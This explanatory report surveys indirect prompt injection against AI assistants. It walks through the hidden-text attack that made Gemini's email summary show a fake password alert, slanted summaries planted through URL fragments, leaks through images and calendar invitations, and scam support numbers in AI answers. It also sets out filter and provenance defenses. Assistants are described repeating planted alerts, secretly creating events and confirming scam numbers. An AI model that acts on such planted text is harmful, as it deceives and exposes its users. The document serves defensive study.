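# Output Filters, Source Labels and Warnings Against Manipulated AI Assistant Answers

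## How planted text becomes a false answer, and where a defense can act

An AI assistant is a program that runs on a large language model, a system that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. People use assistants to summarise email, answer questions about web pages and search their own files. In each case the assistant processes text that someone other than its user wrote, and that person may have planted instructions in it to change what the assistant does or says. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and the planted text is the injected instruction. If the instruction works and the reply misleads the user, for example with a false security alert or a scammer's phone number, the reply is a deceptive answer.

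*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept of indirect injection and demonstrated it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, and on test applications built for the study. Most earlier work on manipulated prompts had assumed that the attacker was the user, but in an indirect injection the user is the victim, and the attacker may never interact with the assistant.

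### From the request to the screen

Suppose a user asks for a summary of an unread email. The application fetches the message, joins it to the user's request and the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and passes the result to the model as one text. Microsoft (2025) describes the same joining step for a web page. The model generates a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Finally, the renderer, the part of the application that turns the model's text into clickable links, images and formatting, displays the reply.

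The problem starts when the application joins the system prompt, the user's turn and outside material into one stream of tokens. Developers label each part, but the labels are in the same stream, and nothing in the way a model works forces it to follow them. David C's article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, compares this with an older attack. In SQL injection, a visitor to a website types database commands into a form field, and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database engine never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. If a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the screening software to approve it,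 that line reaches the model in the same form as the recruiter's instructions. David C concludes that developers can make such attacks less likely and less damaging, but may never be able to rule them out.

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev et al., 2024) introduced the first quantitative score for this ability and tested nine models. None had a dedicated mechanism for the separation, and neither better prompts nor further training produced a model that separated the two reliably and remained useful. Those models are old now, but newer ones have a related weakness. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer who is speaking more from how a text sounds than from its label. One proposed remedy is to change the model itself. An ordinary model converts instructions and data into numbers in the same way, whereas *ASIDE* (2025)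 describes a design that rotates the numerical representation of the data, so that the two differ from the first step. Models with this design separated instructions from data better, even without special safety training, but the design does not guarantee the separation as a database engine does.

### One email, five points of defense

In a harmless invented example, a building manager writes to the tenants that the lift will be out of service on Tuesday morning. Below the signature, in white letters on a white background, the manager adds an instruction telling any assistant that summarises the message to mention free cake in the lobby on Thursday. The assistant follows the instruction, so a tenant who reads only the summary learns about the lift but also expects cake that doesn't exist.

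**Cleaning the input.** Before the model receives the email, the application can delete text that a human reader could not see, such as white-on-white text, letters of near-zero size and comments in the page code. This would remove the line about the cake, but not if the manager had put it in ordinary black type at the end of a long message.

Removing a page's formatting but keeping its words can make a model more likely to follow planted instructions. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, took 100 distinct injected instructions from real web pages and had 13 models summarise those pages in four formats, for 5,200 runs in all. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs when the page was flattened to plain text, 1.1% when the HTML code was left in, and 0.2% when they received the raw server response. The researchers' explanation is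 that the code contains clues that a passage is hidden, and flattening the page removes them. The gap somewhat overstates the benefit of keeping the code, because the longer formats often exceeded what a model could take in, and about a fifth of the HTML runs and a quarter of the raw ones ended in errors.

At this stage, an application can also run the email through an injection classifier, a model trained to decide whether a text contains an injected instruction. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) is sceptical of relying on one, because the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, which means manipulating people with plausible stories. Detecting such an attack is about as hard as detecting a lie, and the classifier often lacks the context that would expose it.

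**Marking the input.** The application can keep all of the email's content but mark or transform it so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request. Microsoft calls this technique spotlighting. The cake instruction still reaches the model, but it is marked as coming from outside, and the system prompt tells the model not to obey anything marked this way.

**The model's own resistance.** Developers train models to ignore instructions in documents. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it has seen against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. Those attacks, however, mostly try to make the assistant send secrets to a stranger, which is much easier to spot than a line about cake or one that slightly slants a summary. In the tests by Khodayari and colleagues, the closed-source models followed the planted text in 5 of 800 runs and the small open ones in 50 of 1,200, so resistance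 varies considerably by model. In six cases, a model identified the malicious instruction and carried it out anyway.

**Checking the output.** An output filter runs on the finished answer before the user sees it, and can block, change or flag it. For example, it might redact a link or phone number, replacing it with a notice. The sentence about cake contains neither, so a filter would have to compare the summary with the email to catch it. Even then, if the filter uses a version of the email that includes the hidden line, the source supports the sentence.

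**Display to the user.** The renderer can block an image from loading or show a web address without making it clickable. The interface can also add a warning or an origin label, a visible mark showing which parts of the answer come from third-party content. If a label attributes the mention of cake to the manager's email, the tenant can open the email and see that it doesn't mention cake, but the tenant asked for a summary to avoid opening the email.

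These measures differ in reliability. Microsoft separates probabilistic defenses, which lower the chance that an attack works, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does. Marking, training and classifiers are probabilistic. A renderer that never loads outside images is deterministic, but only against attacks that need an outside image. Defenses are therefore usually combined. Google, for example, describes safeguards for its Gemini assistant at each stage of the prompt lifecycle, and Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem that can be solved once and set aside.

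### Stealing data, triggering an action, misleading the user

The cake email is an unusual security example because nothing leaves the tenant's account and the assistant only answers. Most published defenses start from attacks with a more tangible aim.

One such aim is to steal data, which security engineers call data exfiltration. The injected instruction directs the model to find private information and write it into a web address on the attacker's server. If the address is for an image, the user's browser requests it automatically and sends the data with the request. If it is for a link, the user has to click. A developer can block this kind of leak by closing the channel that carries the data. Microsoft did so after an outside researcher, Johann Rehberger, reported a leak through images, and it then blocked certain untrusted links as well.

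An attacker may instead want the assistant to act, such as by sending phishing messages to the user's colleagues or running a command on the user's computer. The developer can limit the assistant's permissions or require the user's consent before it acts. For example, Outlook's assistant drafts an email, but the user has to press send.

From here on, this report covers the remaining aim, which is to mislead the user. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues described two classes of this: fraud, in which the assistant recommends a scam site or asks for a password, and manipulated content, in which it gives a wrong summary of a document or of somebody else's email. Microsoft (2026) describes a scenario of the second kind. A finance analyst opens a link to an article on a trusted news site and asks an AI tool to summarise it. The link ends in a fragment, the part of a web address after the # sign, which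 never reaches the news site's server. An attacker has written an instruction there to make the summary highly negative. The tool copies the full address into its prompt, and the analyst gets a slanted summary of a genuine article. No data leaves the company, the tool takes no action, and the analyst has done nothing careless.

Defenses against theft and unwanted actions can do little in such a case. OpenAI analyses attacks in terms of a source, through which the attacker influences the system, and a sink, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. OpenAI's safeguards act at the sink. With a slanted summary, the sink is the analyst's judgment, and no program can ask for confirmation there because the user has already requested the answer and is harmed by reading it.

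It is also not entirely clear whether such a case counts as a security flaw. In its 2025 account, Microsoft treats an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as data theft or unintended actions. In its 2026 scenario, Microsoft acknowledges that a biased summary does not directly compromise any system but says it can still affect decisions inside a company. The categories also overlap in practice. A false alert containing a phishing link misleads the user and then leads to theft. A filter that removes the link stops the theft but may leave the false alert in place.

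### How common injected instructions are on the public web

Khodayari and colleagues also made one of the first large counts of injections outside the laboratory. They processed about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, separate websites). Running a language model on all of it would have been too expensive, so they searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, mostly variations on known patterns such as telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions. The search found 27,860 matches, many of them harmless because tutorials and news reports about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Two reviewers sorted the matches through a mix of grouping and manual inspection.

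The Common Crawl data contained 12,075 confirmed injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages in every million and one host in 87,000. Searches of Censys and Shodan, two services that scan machines connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Because those searches targeted known phrases from the start, only the Common Crawl figures can be used to estimate prevalence.

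The researchers then coded each injection by its aims. One injection can have several, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Aim | Typical content | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | Random numbers or endless repetition in place of an answer | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting data | A ban on reusing personal details or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Identifying bots | A telltale word or action that exposes an automated visitor | 3,096 | 245 |
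| Unclear | A new task with no evident purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Manipulating reputation | Praise for a product, a forced citation, a positive review | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | A request for the system prompt or for secrets | 13 | 10 |

Many of these injections are website owners' responses to programs that copy their pages. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had placed about 81% of the injections on their own sites. The injections in the reputation row, roughly a tenth of the collection, are the closest to a deceptive answer. Another pattern, directing the assistant to send its user to a different website, accounts for 1,262 injections, all on a single host. The coding scheme has no category for fake security alerts or scam phone numbers. About 87% of all the injections were invisible to a human visitor. About half were in HTTP headers, technical fields that accompany a page,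 so a model given only the page's text would never receive them.

These numbers are a poor measure of the danger. Khodayari and colleagues call them a lower bound, because a phrase search misses disguised wording, languages other than English and text inside images, and because a site can serve the injection only to AI visitors. They also report that 99% of the injections openly replace the model's task, which is partly to be expected because the search looked for phrases that do so. Such a search is least likely to find the plausible, conversational attacks that OpenAI regards as the most effective.

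Google published a similar sweep of Common Crawl in April 2026, using phrase matching, then its Gemini model to judge intent, then human review. It too found mostly pranks, search-engine promotion and attempts to deter AI visitors, and the malicious cases showed little sophistication. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no base figure, so the rise could be from a very small number. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, anything behind a login and private mailboxes, so neither sweep can show how often injected instructions arrive by email.

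## The fake Gmail password alert, and filtering phone numbers and links

The email case that drew the most specific proposals for a defense was a demonstration rather than an attack. It was published on 10 July 2025 on the site of 0DIN, Mozilla's program for rewarding outside researchers who report flaws in AI systems. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes an email with a paragraph that Gmail displayed as blank space because the sender had made the text white and set its size to zero. The paragraph contained an instruction for Gemini to end its summary with a warning. When the recipient clicked "Summarize this email", the summary ended with a false alert that someone had compromised their Gmail password, along with a phone number to call.

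The email had no link or attachment for a spam filter to catch, and the warning appeared in Google's own summary panel. Figueroa attributes the attack's success partly to the wording of the hidden paragraph, which was made to look like an order from an administrator. Gemini repeated its text word for word. This fits the role confusion that Ye and colleagues describe.

0DIN rated the risk as moderate because bulk mail can spread the attack widely, but each victim still has to ask for a summary. Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI* casts some doubt on whether victims have to ask. Its reporter repeated the attack, got a link into the false alert, and found that hidden text could also steer the summaries Gmail generates automatically for longer threads. Figueroa gives no count of attempts, so the two accounts show that the attack worked in mid-2025 but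 not how often.

Google responded in general terms, telling Knutsson (2025), in *Google AI email summaries can be hacked to hide phishing attacks*, that it had deployed "safeguards to prevent harmful or misleading responses" and had not observed anyone actively exploiting the technique. Google told BleepingComputer that it was still rolling out some of its defenses, according to Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini flaw exploited*. Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) reports that Google also said it had updated its models to identify such instructions and block phishing links.

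Blocking links would help against the reporter's version if Google recognised the link as dangerous, but not against 0DIN's version, which contained only a phone number. Google documents how it redacts suspicious links using its Safe Browsing list of dangerous sites. It did not mention phone numbers in its statement to Knutsson, so it is unclear whether Gemini filters them.

### Deleting text that the reader cannot see

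Figueroa lists five remedies for companies' security teams and three for Google and other providers. Both lists start with removing invisible text before the model receives it.

Spammers often hide text in junk mail to get past filters, not to manipulate summaries. They add harmless words that only a filter will read, so that the message as a whole looks innocent. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports more than a million such emails since April 2026 in a single wave of fake retail rewards. The hiding methods would work equally well for an injected instruction. *Too salty to handle*, by Cisco's security research group Talos, groups these methods into three types. The sender can change the text itself, with a tiny font or a colour that matches the background; switch off its visibility; or put it in a container that has zero width or cuts off whatever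 overflows.

Figueroa's suggested rule for incoming mail removes text with zero font size, zero opacity or white color. A sender can get past it with a zero-width container, and it also deletes white lettering on a dark banner, which the reader can see. Any fixed list of styles will miss some hidden text and delete some visible text. It is more dependable to work out what the message looks like on screen and keep only that. Barracuda, which sells email security, also argues that a defense should analyse what the user sees and not just the source code.

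Given the risk that Khodayari and colleagues found in flattened pages, an application has to delete the hidden words before it flattens the message, while the styling still shows which words are hidden. For the same reason, another of Figueroa's remedies, a standing instruction telling the model to ignore visually hidden content, can only work if the model receives the styling.

Legitimate emails also contain hidden elements. Marketing messages include invisible images that record when someone opens them, and many emails carry separate layouts for phones and desktop screens, one of which is always hidden. Cisco Talos searched a month of mail that its customers had reclassified and found hidden content in both spam and legitimate messages, though far more often in spam. Deleting hidden text from the copy that goes to the model does little harm, because the user wasn't going to read it anyway.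 Figueroa also suggests automatically isolating any email that contains hidden elements, which is much harsher because it would hold back ordinary newsletters along with the attacks.

Two of Figueroa's proposals for providers concern display. The interface should visually separate the assistant's own text from quoted material, and it should offer a trace that answers the question "Why was this line added?" In the password case, a good trace would show the user the hidden paragraph, making it clear that the warning came from the email's sender and not from Google. Figueroa does not specify how to build such a trace. If the application asked the model for the reason, the planted text could shape that reply too, so the application itself would have to match each line with its source.

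### A filter for the finished summary

Deleting hidden text does not stop an instruction in plain view, and it may miss text hidden by a new method. Figueroa also proposes scanning Gemini's summary for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent security language, and flagging or suppressing anything found. Applied literally, this would catch a dentist's reminder as well as a scam. The version below adds the checks a developer would need to tell them apart. It is an illustration, not any vendor's product, and all its emails and numbers are invented.

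The filter first extracts the phone numbers, web addresses and email addresses from the summary, each with the person or organisation the summary connects it to. It also extracts any sentence that raises an alarm about a password, an account or a payment. Simple pattern matching finds most of these, but it will miss a number spelled out in words unless the developer has allowed for that.

The filter next normalises every item, converting it to one standard form so that it can be compared with others. For phone numbers the natural choice is E.164, the international numbering plan. An E.164 number has a plus sign, a country code of one to three digits, the area code and the subscriber's number, with at most 15 digits in all. "(0161) 496-0142" and "+44 161 496 0142" both become +441614960142. If a number has no country code, the filter has to guess the country, usually from the user's location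 or the sender's. The filter also removes zero-width characters, which take up no space on screen. Cisco Talos found spammers putting them between the letters of brand names to defeat matching, and they would disguise a phone number in the same way. For a link, the filter compares the real destination and ignores the words on the button.

The filter then checks whether each item appears in the visible part of the email. It works out what would appear on screen, normalises the numbers and links there, and looks for a match. A link counts as visible if the user can see the button or words that lead to it. A number that fails this check came either from hidden text or from the model, which may have made it up.

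The filter checks items that pass against a trusted directory, a list of organisations and their contact details that outsiders cannot edit. The directory might combine the user's own contacts, an employer's staff list and the official numbers of banks and airlines. The filter has to look up the organisation named in the summary to check that the number belongs to that organisation and not to someone else. The directory may list that number for the organisation, list only different ones, or have no entry for the organisation.

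A chatbot is no substitute for a directory when checking a phone number. Willison (2024) recounts how a man pasted a number into Meta AI, the assistant in Facebook Messenger, and asked whether it was a Facebook helpline. Meta AI said that it was and that Meta listed it as a support contact, but the number belonged to a scammer.

Last, the filter keeps, labels or removes each item:

- If the item does not occur in the visible email, the filter removes it and leaves a notice.
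- If the directory confirms the item, it stays.
- If the directory has only other details for that organisation, the filter removes the item.
- If the directory has no entry, the item stays as plain text that the user can't click, with a label such as "from the email, not verified".
- If a sentence raises an alarm that the visible email does not contain, the filter removes the whole sentence.

Here are six summary lines from six different emails.

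| Line in the summary | What the checks find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Your dentist has moved your check-up to 14 May. Call 0161 496 0142 to change it." | Visible in the email; matches the user's contacts | Keep |
| "The plumber can come on Friday. His mobile is 07700 900318." | Visible; no directory entry | Keep with label |
| "Security alert: someone has your password. Call 0808 157 0166." | Neither the number nor the alarm is in the visible email | Remove the sentence and the number |
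| "Your bank has stopped a payment of £349. Call 0808 157 0127 to release it." | Visible; the directory lists other numbers for this bank | Remove the number |
| "The hotel's front desk is on 01632 960455." | The number is only in a picture, so the text check fails | Remove the number |
| "Reply to this email with your date of birth to confirm your place." | No number, link or alarm | No change |

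The third line is 0DIN's case, and it shows why the filter needs a separate rule for alarms. If the filter removed only the phone number, the false warning would still worry the user, who might well search the web for Google's support line.

The fourth line is a scam written in visible text, so neither stripping hidden text nor the visibility check would catch it. The filter catches it only because the email impersonates a bank that is in the directory. If the scammer had invented a "Payment Protection Centre", the directory would have had no entry for it, and the number would have stayed in the summary with the same label as the plumber's. The filter could not distinguish the two numbers, and the decision would be left to a user with little more information.

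The filter makes a mistake with the hotel's number, which is real and visible to the guest but is part of an image. Software that reads text in images would fix this, but it would also make the filter accept a scammer's picture as visible text. Cisco Talos has found scammers putting phone numbers in image and PDF attachments to get past filters.

The filter misses the request to reply by email because it contains no phone number or link to extract. A user who replied would send their date of birth to whoever sent the message. To stop this, the filter would have to judge what the user is being asked to do. False answers that contain no link, number or alarm pose the same kind of problem.

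### What the user loses

When the filter removes the hotel's number, the guest has to open the email to find it, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. This is tolerable if it happens rarely and the notice makes clear that a number is missing. It is worse for someone who listens to summaries while driving, or who needs to reach a clinic quickly. If the filter often removes good numbers, people also get used to opening the original email, which in the bank example shows the scammer's number without any warning. For an organisation in the directory, it would be better to replace the number with the official one than to remove it.

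A stricter filter could drop every number that the directory does not confirm. This would remove the number for the invented "Payment Protection Centre", but also the numbers of the plumber, the new babysitter and most small firms. How many legitimate numbers a user loses depends mainly on how complete the directory is, and a complete directory of phone numbers is hard to build.

### Why a phone number is harder to vet than a link

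A filter can check a web address by looking up when the domain name was registered, opening the page with a scanner, or consulting the lists of dangerous sites that browser makers share. With an unfamiliar phone number, the only way to find out who answers is to call it.

Lists of known scam numbers are of limited help because the numbers change quickly. Cisco Talos' *Insights into the clustering and reuse of phone numbers in scam emails* covers 1,652 different numbers from scam emails that impersonated brands such as PayPal and Norton LifeLock and were sent between 26 February and 31 March 2026. Only 108 of the numbers, about 6.5%, were active for more than one day, so a list that reached the filter a day late would have missed most of them while they were in use. Cisco Talos also gives a median lifespan of about 14 days. That figure can't describe the whole sample, and it is hard to reconcile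 with the remark that most numbers last two to six days. It may apply only to some of the longer-lived numbers.

Warnings about phone numbers tend to circulate more slowly than warnings about web addresses, and some scammers stop using a number for a few days and then return to it. Scammers can also discard numbers, because internet telephone services sell them cheaply, often in consecutive blocks through an automated interface. If a phone company blocks one number, the scammer moves on to the next. A filter could treat numbers adjacent to a known scam number as suspect, but an honest business may hold one of them.

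The type of line is a weak clue as well. Six of the ten largest campaigns in the sample used internet telephony, and Cisco Talos' earlier article *PDFs portable documents or perfect deliveries for phish* explains that these numbers are much harder to trace to a person or place than ordinary ones. But plenty of legitimate companies use internet telephony too, and some scammers choose a landline with a local area code to look like a nearby bank.

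Once the user has read a number, there are few chances left to stop the call. A browser can still warn someone who clicks a bad link, but a phone connects the call without a warning. *Googles AI-svar serverar bluffnummer*, an article on the Swedish business news site Dagens PS, makes this point about rules that took effect on 1 August 2026. The rules require phone companies to stop scam calls from hijacked numbers, but they don't stop calls that the victim dials.

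An assistant can also give out a wrong number that doesn't belong to a scammer. According to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number*, the two assistants gave a Spanish engineer's private number to people trying to reach pharmacies and other businesses, and he received at least eight misdirected contacts in three months. A list of scam numbers wouldn't include his, but a directory of the pharmacies' real numbers would expose the error. This is a reason for the filter to check numbers against a list of known good ones instead of known bad ones.

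### Scam support numbers in AI search answers

If a filter removes a phone number from a summary, the user may look for it with a search engine or a chatbot, where scammers have been planting numbers for years. Ovide (2024), in *Don’t trust Google for customer service numbers*, reported that people who know Google's workings well needed about 22 minutes to get a bogus business number placed prominently in its ordinary search results. AI answers draw on the same web pages but often present a single number as the answer.

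*Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (The Washington Post, August 2025) described how Alex Rivlin, who runs a real estate company in Las Vegas, tried to book a shuttle to a cruise ship. He called a number that, he said, Google's AI Overview had highlighted for Royal Caribbean. The person who answered knew the prices and pick-up points in Venice, and Rivlin agreed to pay $768. The next day, two fraudulent charges appeared on his card. He cancelled the card and got the money back. The newspaper found that Google and ChatGPT gave the same number for other cruise lines.

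In most of these cases, the scammer publishes a false claim that a phone number belongs to a certain company, rather than injecting an instruction, and the assistant repeats the claim. Aurascape, a security company, stressed this distinction in December 2025, when it described an assistant that gave a scam call centre's number as the official reservations line of Emirates. Aurascape believed it had found the first real campaign of this type, but *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs* (2025), by the security company ZeroFox, had described a very similar one in July. It traced fake support numbers to PDF files on government and university websites, with matching text on public forums, and found the numbers in AI answers.

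The visibility check is useless on the open web, because the scammer wants the number to be seen. The filter also can't rely on a page's domain, given what ZeroFox found on university sites, or on how many pages agree, since the scammer can write them all. In *Engine Fault*, Woodard (2025) counted more than 150 fake support pages impersonating 14 airlines. The Serbian news site Kurir, in *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima*, describes a larger campaign with tens of thousands of pages and more than 370 brands, which researchers named Dark Sourcery. When the researchers called some of the numbers, whoever answered offered help with a flight booking or a bank account, and the conversation could then turn to card details. Kurir adds that nobody knows how many people have fallen for it.

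It is also unclear how often assistants give out such numbers. Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* comes closest to a measurement. The marketing agency asked seven AI search tools 178 questions about companies' phone numbers and judged 36% of the numbers wrong. But a wrong number may just be out of date, so the share that leads to scammers could be far smaller.

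Google told The Washington Post that its AI Overviews and search results effectively direct people to official contacts for common types of searches, and that it was working on "rarer queries like these". OpenAI said that many of the pages behind the bogus cruise number seemed to be gone, but that ChatGPT's information can take time to update. ABP Live's *Google’s AI Search Is Accidentally Helping Scammers* reports that Google later told the magazine Wired its protections were "highly effective". But on 28 September 2026, Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* reported that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search were still sending people to fake call centres for airlines, travel platforms and banks.

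Lily Ray, a search specialist interviewed by The Washington Post, said Google should not show an AI Overview when someone searches for a business's phone number. She and another analyst, Mike Blumenthal, also said Google should take these numbers only from the databases of vetted business information it already has. Google's *Our latest fraud and scams advisory* mentions a dedicated feature for official customer support contacts, which is part of what this would require. An airline or a bank is easy to include in such a directory, but a shuttle company in Venice may have no entry. The assistant would then have to say that it has no verified number.

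## Google's published defenses for Gemini

Google described its defenses against planted instructions four weeks before 0DIN published the false password alert. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) covers the Gemini app and the Gemini features in Workspace, the office suite that includes Gmail, Docs and Drive. Google had trained Gemini 2.5, its model at the time, on examples of attacks, and it added five defenses around the model. The table lists image removal and link redaction separately, although Google counts them as one defense.

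| Defense | What it examines | When it runs | Effect on a merely misleading answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content classifiers | Emails, files and other material for the answer | Before the model uses the material | Can prevent it, if they recognise the planted instruction |
| Security reminders | Nothing; they add text around the material | When the application assembles the prompt | Can prevent it, if the model follows them |
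| Image removal | Addresses of outside images in the answer | Before display | None |
| Link redaction | Web addresses in the answer | Before display | Removes a link that Google considers unsafe, but leaves the words |
| User confirmation | Actions that Gemini proposes | Before the action | None |
| Notifications | Whether another defense has stepped in | After that defense has acted | None of their own; they explain what Gemini blocked |

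Of the six defenses in the table, only the classifiers and the reminders deal with the planted instruction itself, and only they could have kept the free cake out of the tenant's summary.

### Checking the material before Gemini answers

Google built the classifiers from a catalog of attacks collected with the help of outside researchers. When a user asks Gemini about Workspace data, the classifiers look for planted instructions in each email or file that the answer would draw on. If they flag every item, Gemini gives no answer, but if they flag only some, it can leave those out and answer from the rest. Google adds on its help page for Workspace users that Gemini may not respond at all when just one of several messages is malicious. A false alarm could therefore leave the user with no answer, for example when a security newsletter quotes an injection to explain it.

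In what Google calls "security thought reinforcement", the application surrounds the email or file with reminders telling the model to carry out the user's task and ignore any hostile instructions in the content. These reminders are tokens in the same stream as the attack, so they can make it less likely to succeed but can't guarantee that it fails. Google's caption for the accompanying diagram goes further than the main text, describing an extra reasoning step that can block an answer even after the classifiers have let the material through.

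Both defenses look for instructions, so neither would stop a plain false claim like the bogus cruise line number.

The July 2025 alert did contain a fairly crude instruction, but it isn't clear whether the classifiers missed it or were not yet running. Google had said in June that it was still rolling them out. After the 0DIN report, TechRepublic's *Hackers Can Hide Malicious Code in Gemini’s Email Summaries* cited a report by the security news site Dark Reading that some of the announced safeguards were not fully in place. The alert is therefore weak evidence of how well the complete set of defenses performs.

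Nicolas Lidzborski, who works on Workspace security at Google, discussed the limits of classifiers in a March 2026 talk. According to ai-era.pages.dev's *Securing Workspace GenAI at Google* (2026), a third-party summary of his transcript and slides, he argued that attackers can get past classifiers with synonyms, translation into less common languages or instructions placed in images. Using a second language model as a judge doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can address instructions to the judge as well.

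Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*, which was online by November 2026, states that no detector catches every attempt at manipulation. It describes classifiers that scan search results, web pages, emails and files before they reach the planner, the part of Gemini that decides what to do next. The model then runs its own checks as it processes the results.

### Removing images and links from the answer

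Models usually write links and images in Markdown, a simple notation that the renderer turns into clickable text and pictures. Google's sanitizer finds images with outside addresses in Gemini's answer and does not load them, which blocks leaks that need no click. Google says this is why EchoLeak, an image-based leak that researchers had found in Microsoft's Copilot, does not apply to Gemini.

That protection covers only the products where Google has installed it. SC Media reports that researchers at Noma Labs found that Gemini Enterprise, a separate Google product for companies, could leak data through an embedded image.

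Link redaction is more relevant to deceptive answers. Google uses Safe Browsing to check the web addresses in Gemini's answer and replaces unsafe ones with "suspicious link removed". If a phishing summary contained a false warning and a link to a fake login page, this would remove the link but leave the warning.

The 2025 post describes redacting links. Google doesn't mention phone numbers in that post, its April 2026 post or its later account of Gemini's defenses, so it is unclear whether Gemini filters them.

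### How Safe Browsing decides that a link is bad

Safe Browsing began as a way to warn people in their web browser. Chromium Blog (2012) describes the basic method. Google's automated systems analyse the pages in its web index and list the ones they identify as phishing or malware. Chrome, Google's browser, checks each page a person visits, along with its pictures and scripts, against the list and shows a large red warning if it finds a match.

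Chrome compares hashes, which are short codes computed from web addresses, instead of the addresses themselves. A match means Google has already listed the address or its site as unsafe. If there is no match, the page may be safe, or Google may not have found it yet.

That distinction matters for new phishing pages because most unsafe sites exist for less than ten minutes, Google (2024) reported. At the time, Chrome's standard protection relied on a list stored on the user's device, which Chrome updated every 30 to 60 minutes, according to Google's *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome*. If a phishing page is online for ten minutes, the chance that an update adds it to the list in that time is at most one in three with updates every 30 minutes and one in six with hourly updates, even if Google finds the page the moment it appears.

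In March 2024, Google introduced real-time checks for Chrome's standard protection, using a list of unsafe sites on Google's servers. A new entry can take effect without waiting for the device's copy of the list to update, but Google still has to discover the page first. Chrome's Enhanced protection mode also uses AI to classify addresses, which can help with pages that are not on any list.

Google says only that Gemini's link detection is "based on" Safe Browsing. According to Lidzborski's talk, every link goes through a Safe Browsing classifier, which would be better than checking links against a stored list. But a classifier can also misjudge a new page, particularly one that looks harmless when Google examines it and changes afterwards. Google assesses more than 10 billion web addresses and files a day, so it is likely to come across a phishing page sent to millions of people, but it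 can more easily miss one built for the staff of a single company.

Gmail creates some summaries automatically, and the user may click a link much later. Google doesn't say whether it checks the link again when the user clicks. Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) reports that Gemini sent links through a google.com address, which would let Google do so.

Such a redirect protects users only from the links its rules cover, as an older case from Colab, Google's online programming notebook, shows. Colab sent links through a confirmation page, but Embrace The Red's *Google Colab AI* (2024) found that it skipped this page for Google's own domains. A planted instruction could therefore make the assistant offer a direct link to a Google Meet video call with a scammer.

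### Checking where a link came from

Safe Browsing assesses a link's destination. Lidzborski also described a check on where the link came from, which he called link grounding. The application searches the material the model received for each link in the answer, and removes any link it doesn't find. The summary of his talk presents this as part of a recommended design, so it is unclear to what extent Gemini already does it.

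If an email contains the address example.com/offer and the answer contains example.com/offer?name=Anna, the two don't match, because the model has added the user's name. Removing the altered address prevents a click from sending the name to the site. The same check catches an address that the model has made up.

A phishing link that the attacker wrote into the email passes the provenance check because the email contains it. If the link is in hidden text, the result depends on which version of the email the application uses for the comparison. Lidzborski recommended removing invisible text before the model receives anything, and the hidden link would then have no source. But a visible link to a new phishing page could pass both the provenance check and Safe Browsing.

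Tenable, a security company, found that checking links in Gemini's answer was not enough even to prevent data theft, because Gemini's browsing tool can send data out before there is an answer to check. Tenable's first planted instruction failed because Gemini flagged the request as suspicious, but a reworded version made Gemini put the user's saved information into a web address and fetch it. According to Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool*, Gemini did this without asking for confirmation. Google has since blocked this method.

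In its later account, Google describes rules that also apply to these requests. They run outside the model, alongside Safe Browsing, and restrict which addresses Gemini can open or pass information to. Google says they are meant to prevent private data from leaking through specially made links. It calls the rules deterministic but does not publish them, so outsiders can't check which addresses they allow.

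### Asking for consent and notifying the user

Before some risky actions, such as deleting calendar events, Gemini shows what it is about to do and waits for the user to agree. A request for only a summary involves no such action, so this safeguard does not apply.

A misleading answer can also hide an action. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes an attack found by Miggo Security. The attacker sent a calendar invitation containing a planted instruction. When the user asked an ordinary question about their schedule, Gemini gave a harmless reply while creating a new event whose description summarized the user's private meetings. Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could read that event. Miggo reported that the user did not have to take any action, so Gemini evidently didn't ask for consent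 before creating the event. Google has fixed the flaw. TechRadar's *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* reports a different gap, in which a user's reply to a harmless question could also approve a hidden request. Google closed that gap in November 2025.

Google has since extended confirmation. A component called the Action Safety Agent compares the user's original request, the steps so far and the details of the next action. It is designed to ask for consent before a high-impact action even if the user has chosen "Always allow" for that site or tool. Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents starting February 2027* (2026) describes similar rules for other companies' AI agents. From 1 February 2027, these agents will have to connect to Workspace through interfaces that Google controls, which require confirmation before an agent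 sends an email, changes who can open a file or edits many items at once. Google also plans to let users and administrators block outside agents from chosen emails and files.

More requests for consent are not always better. Lidzborski warned that people check such requests carefully at first and then turn into "approval bots".

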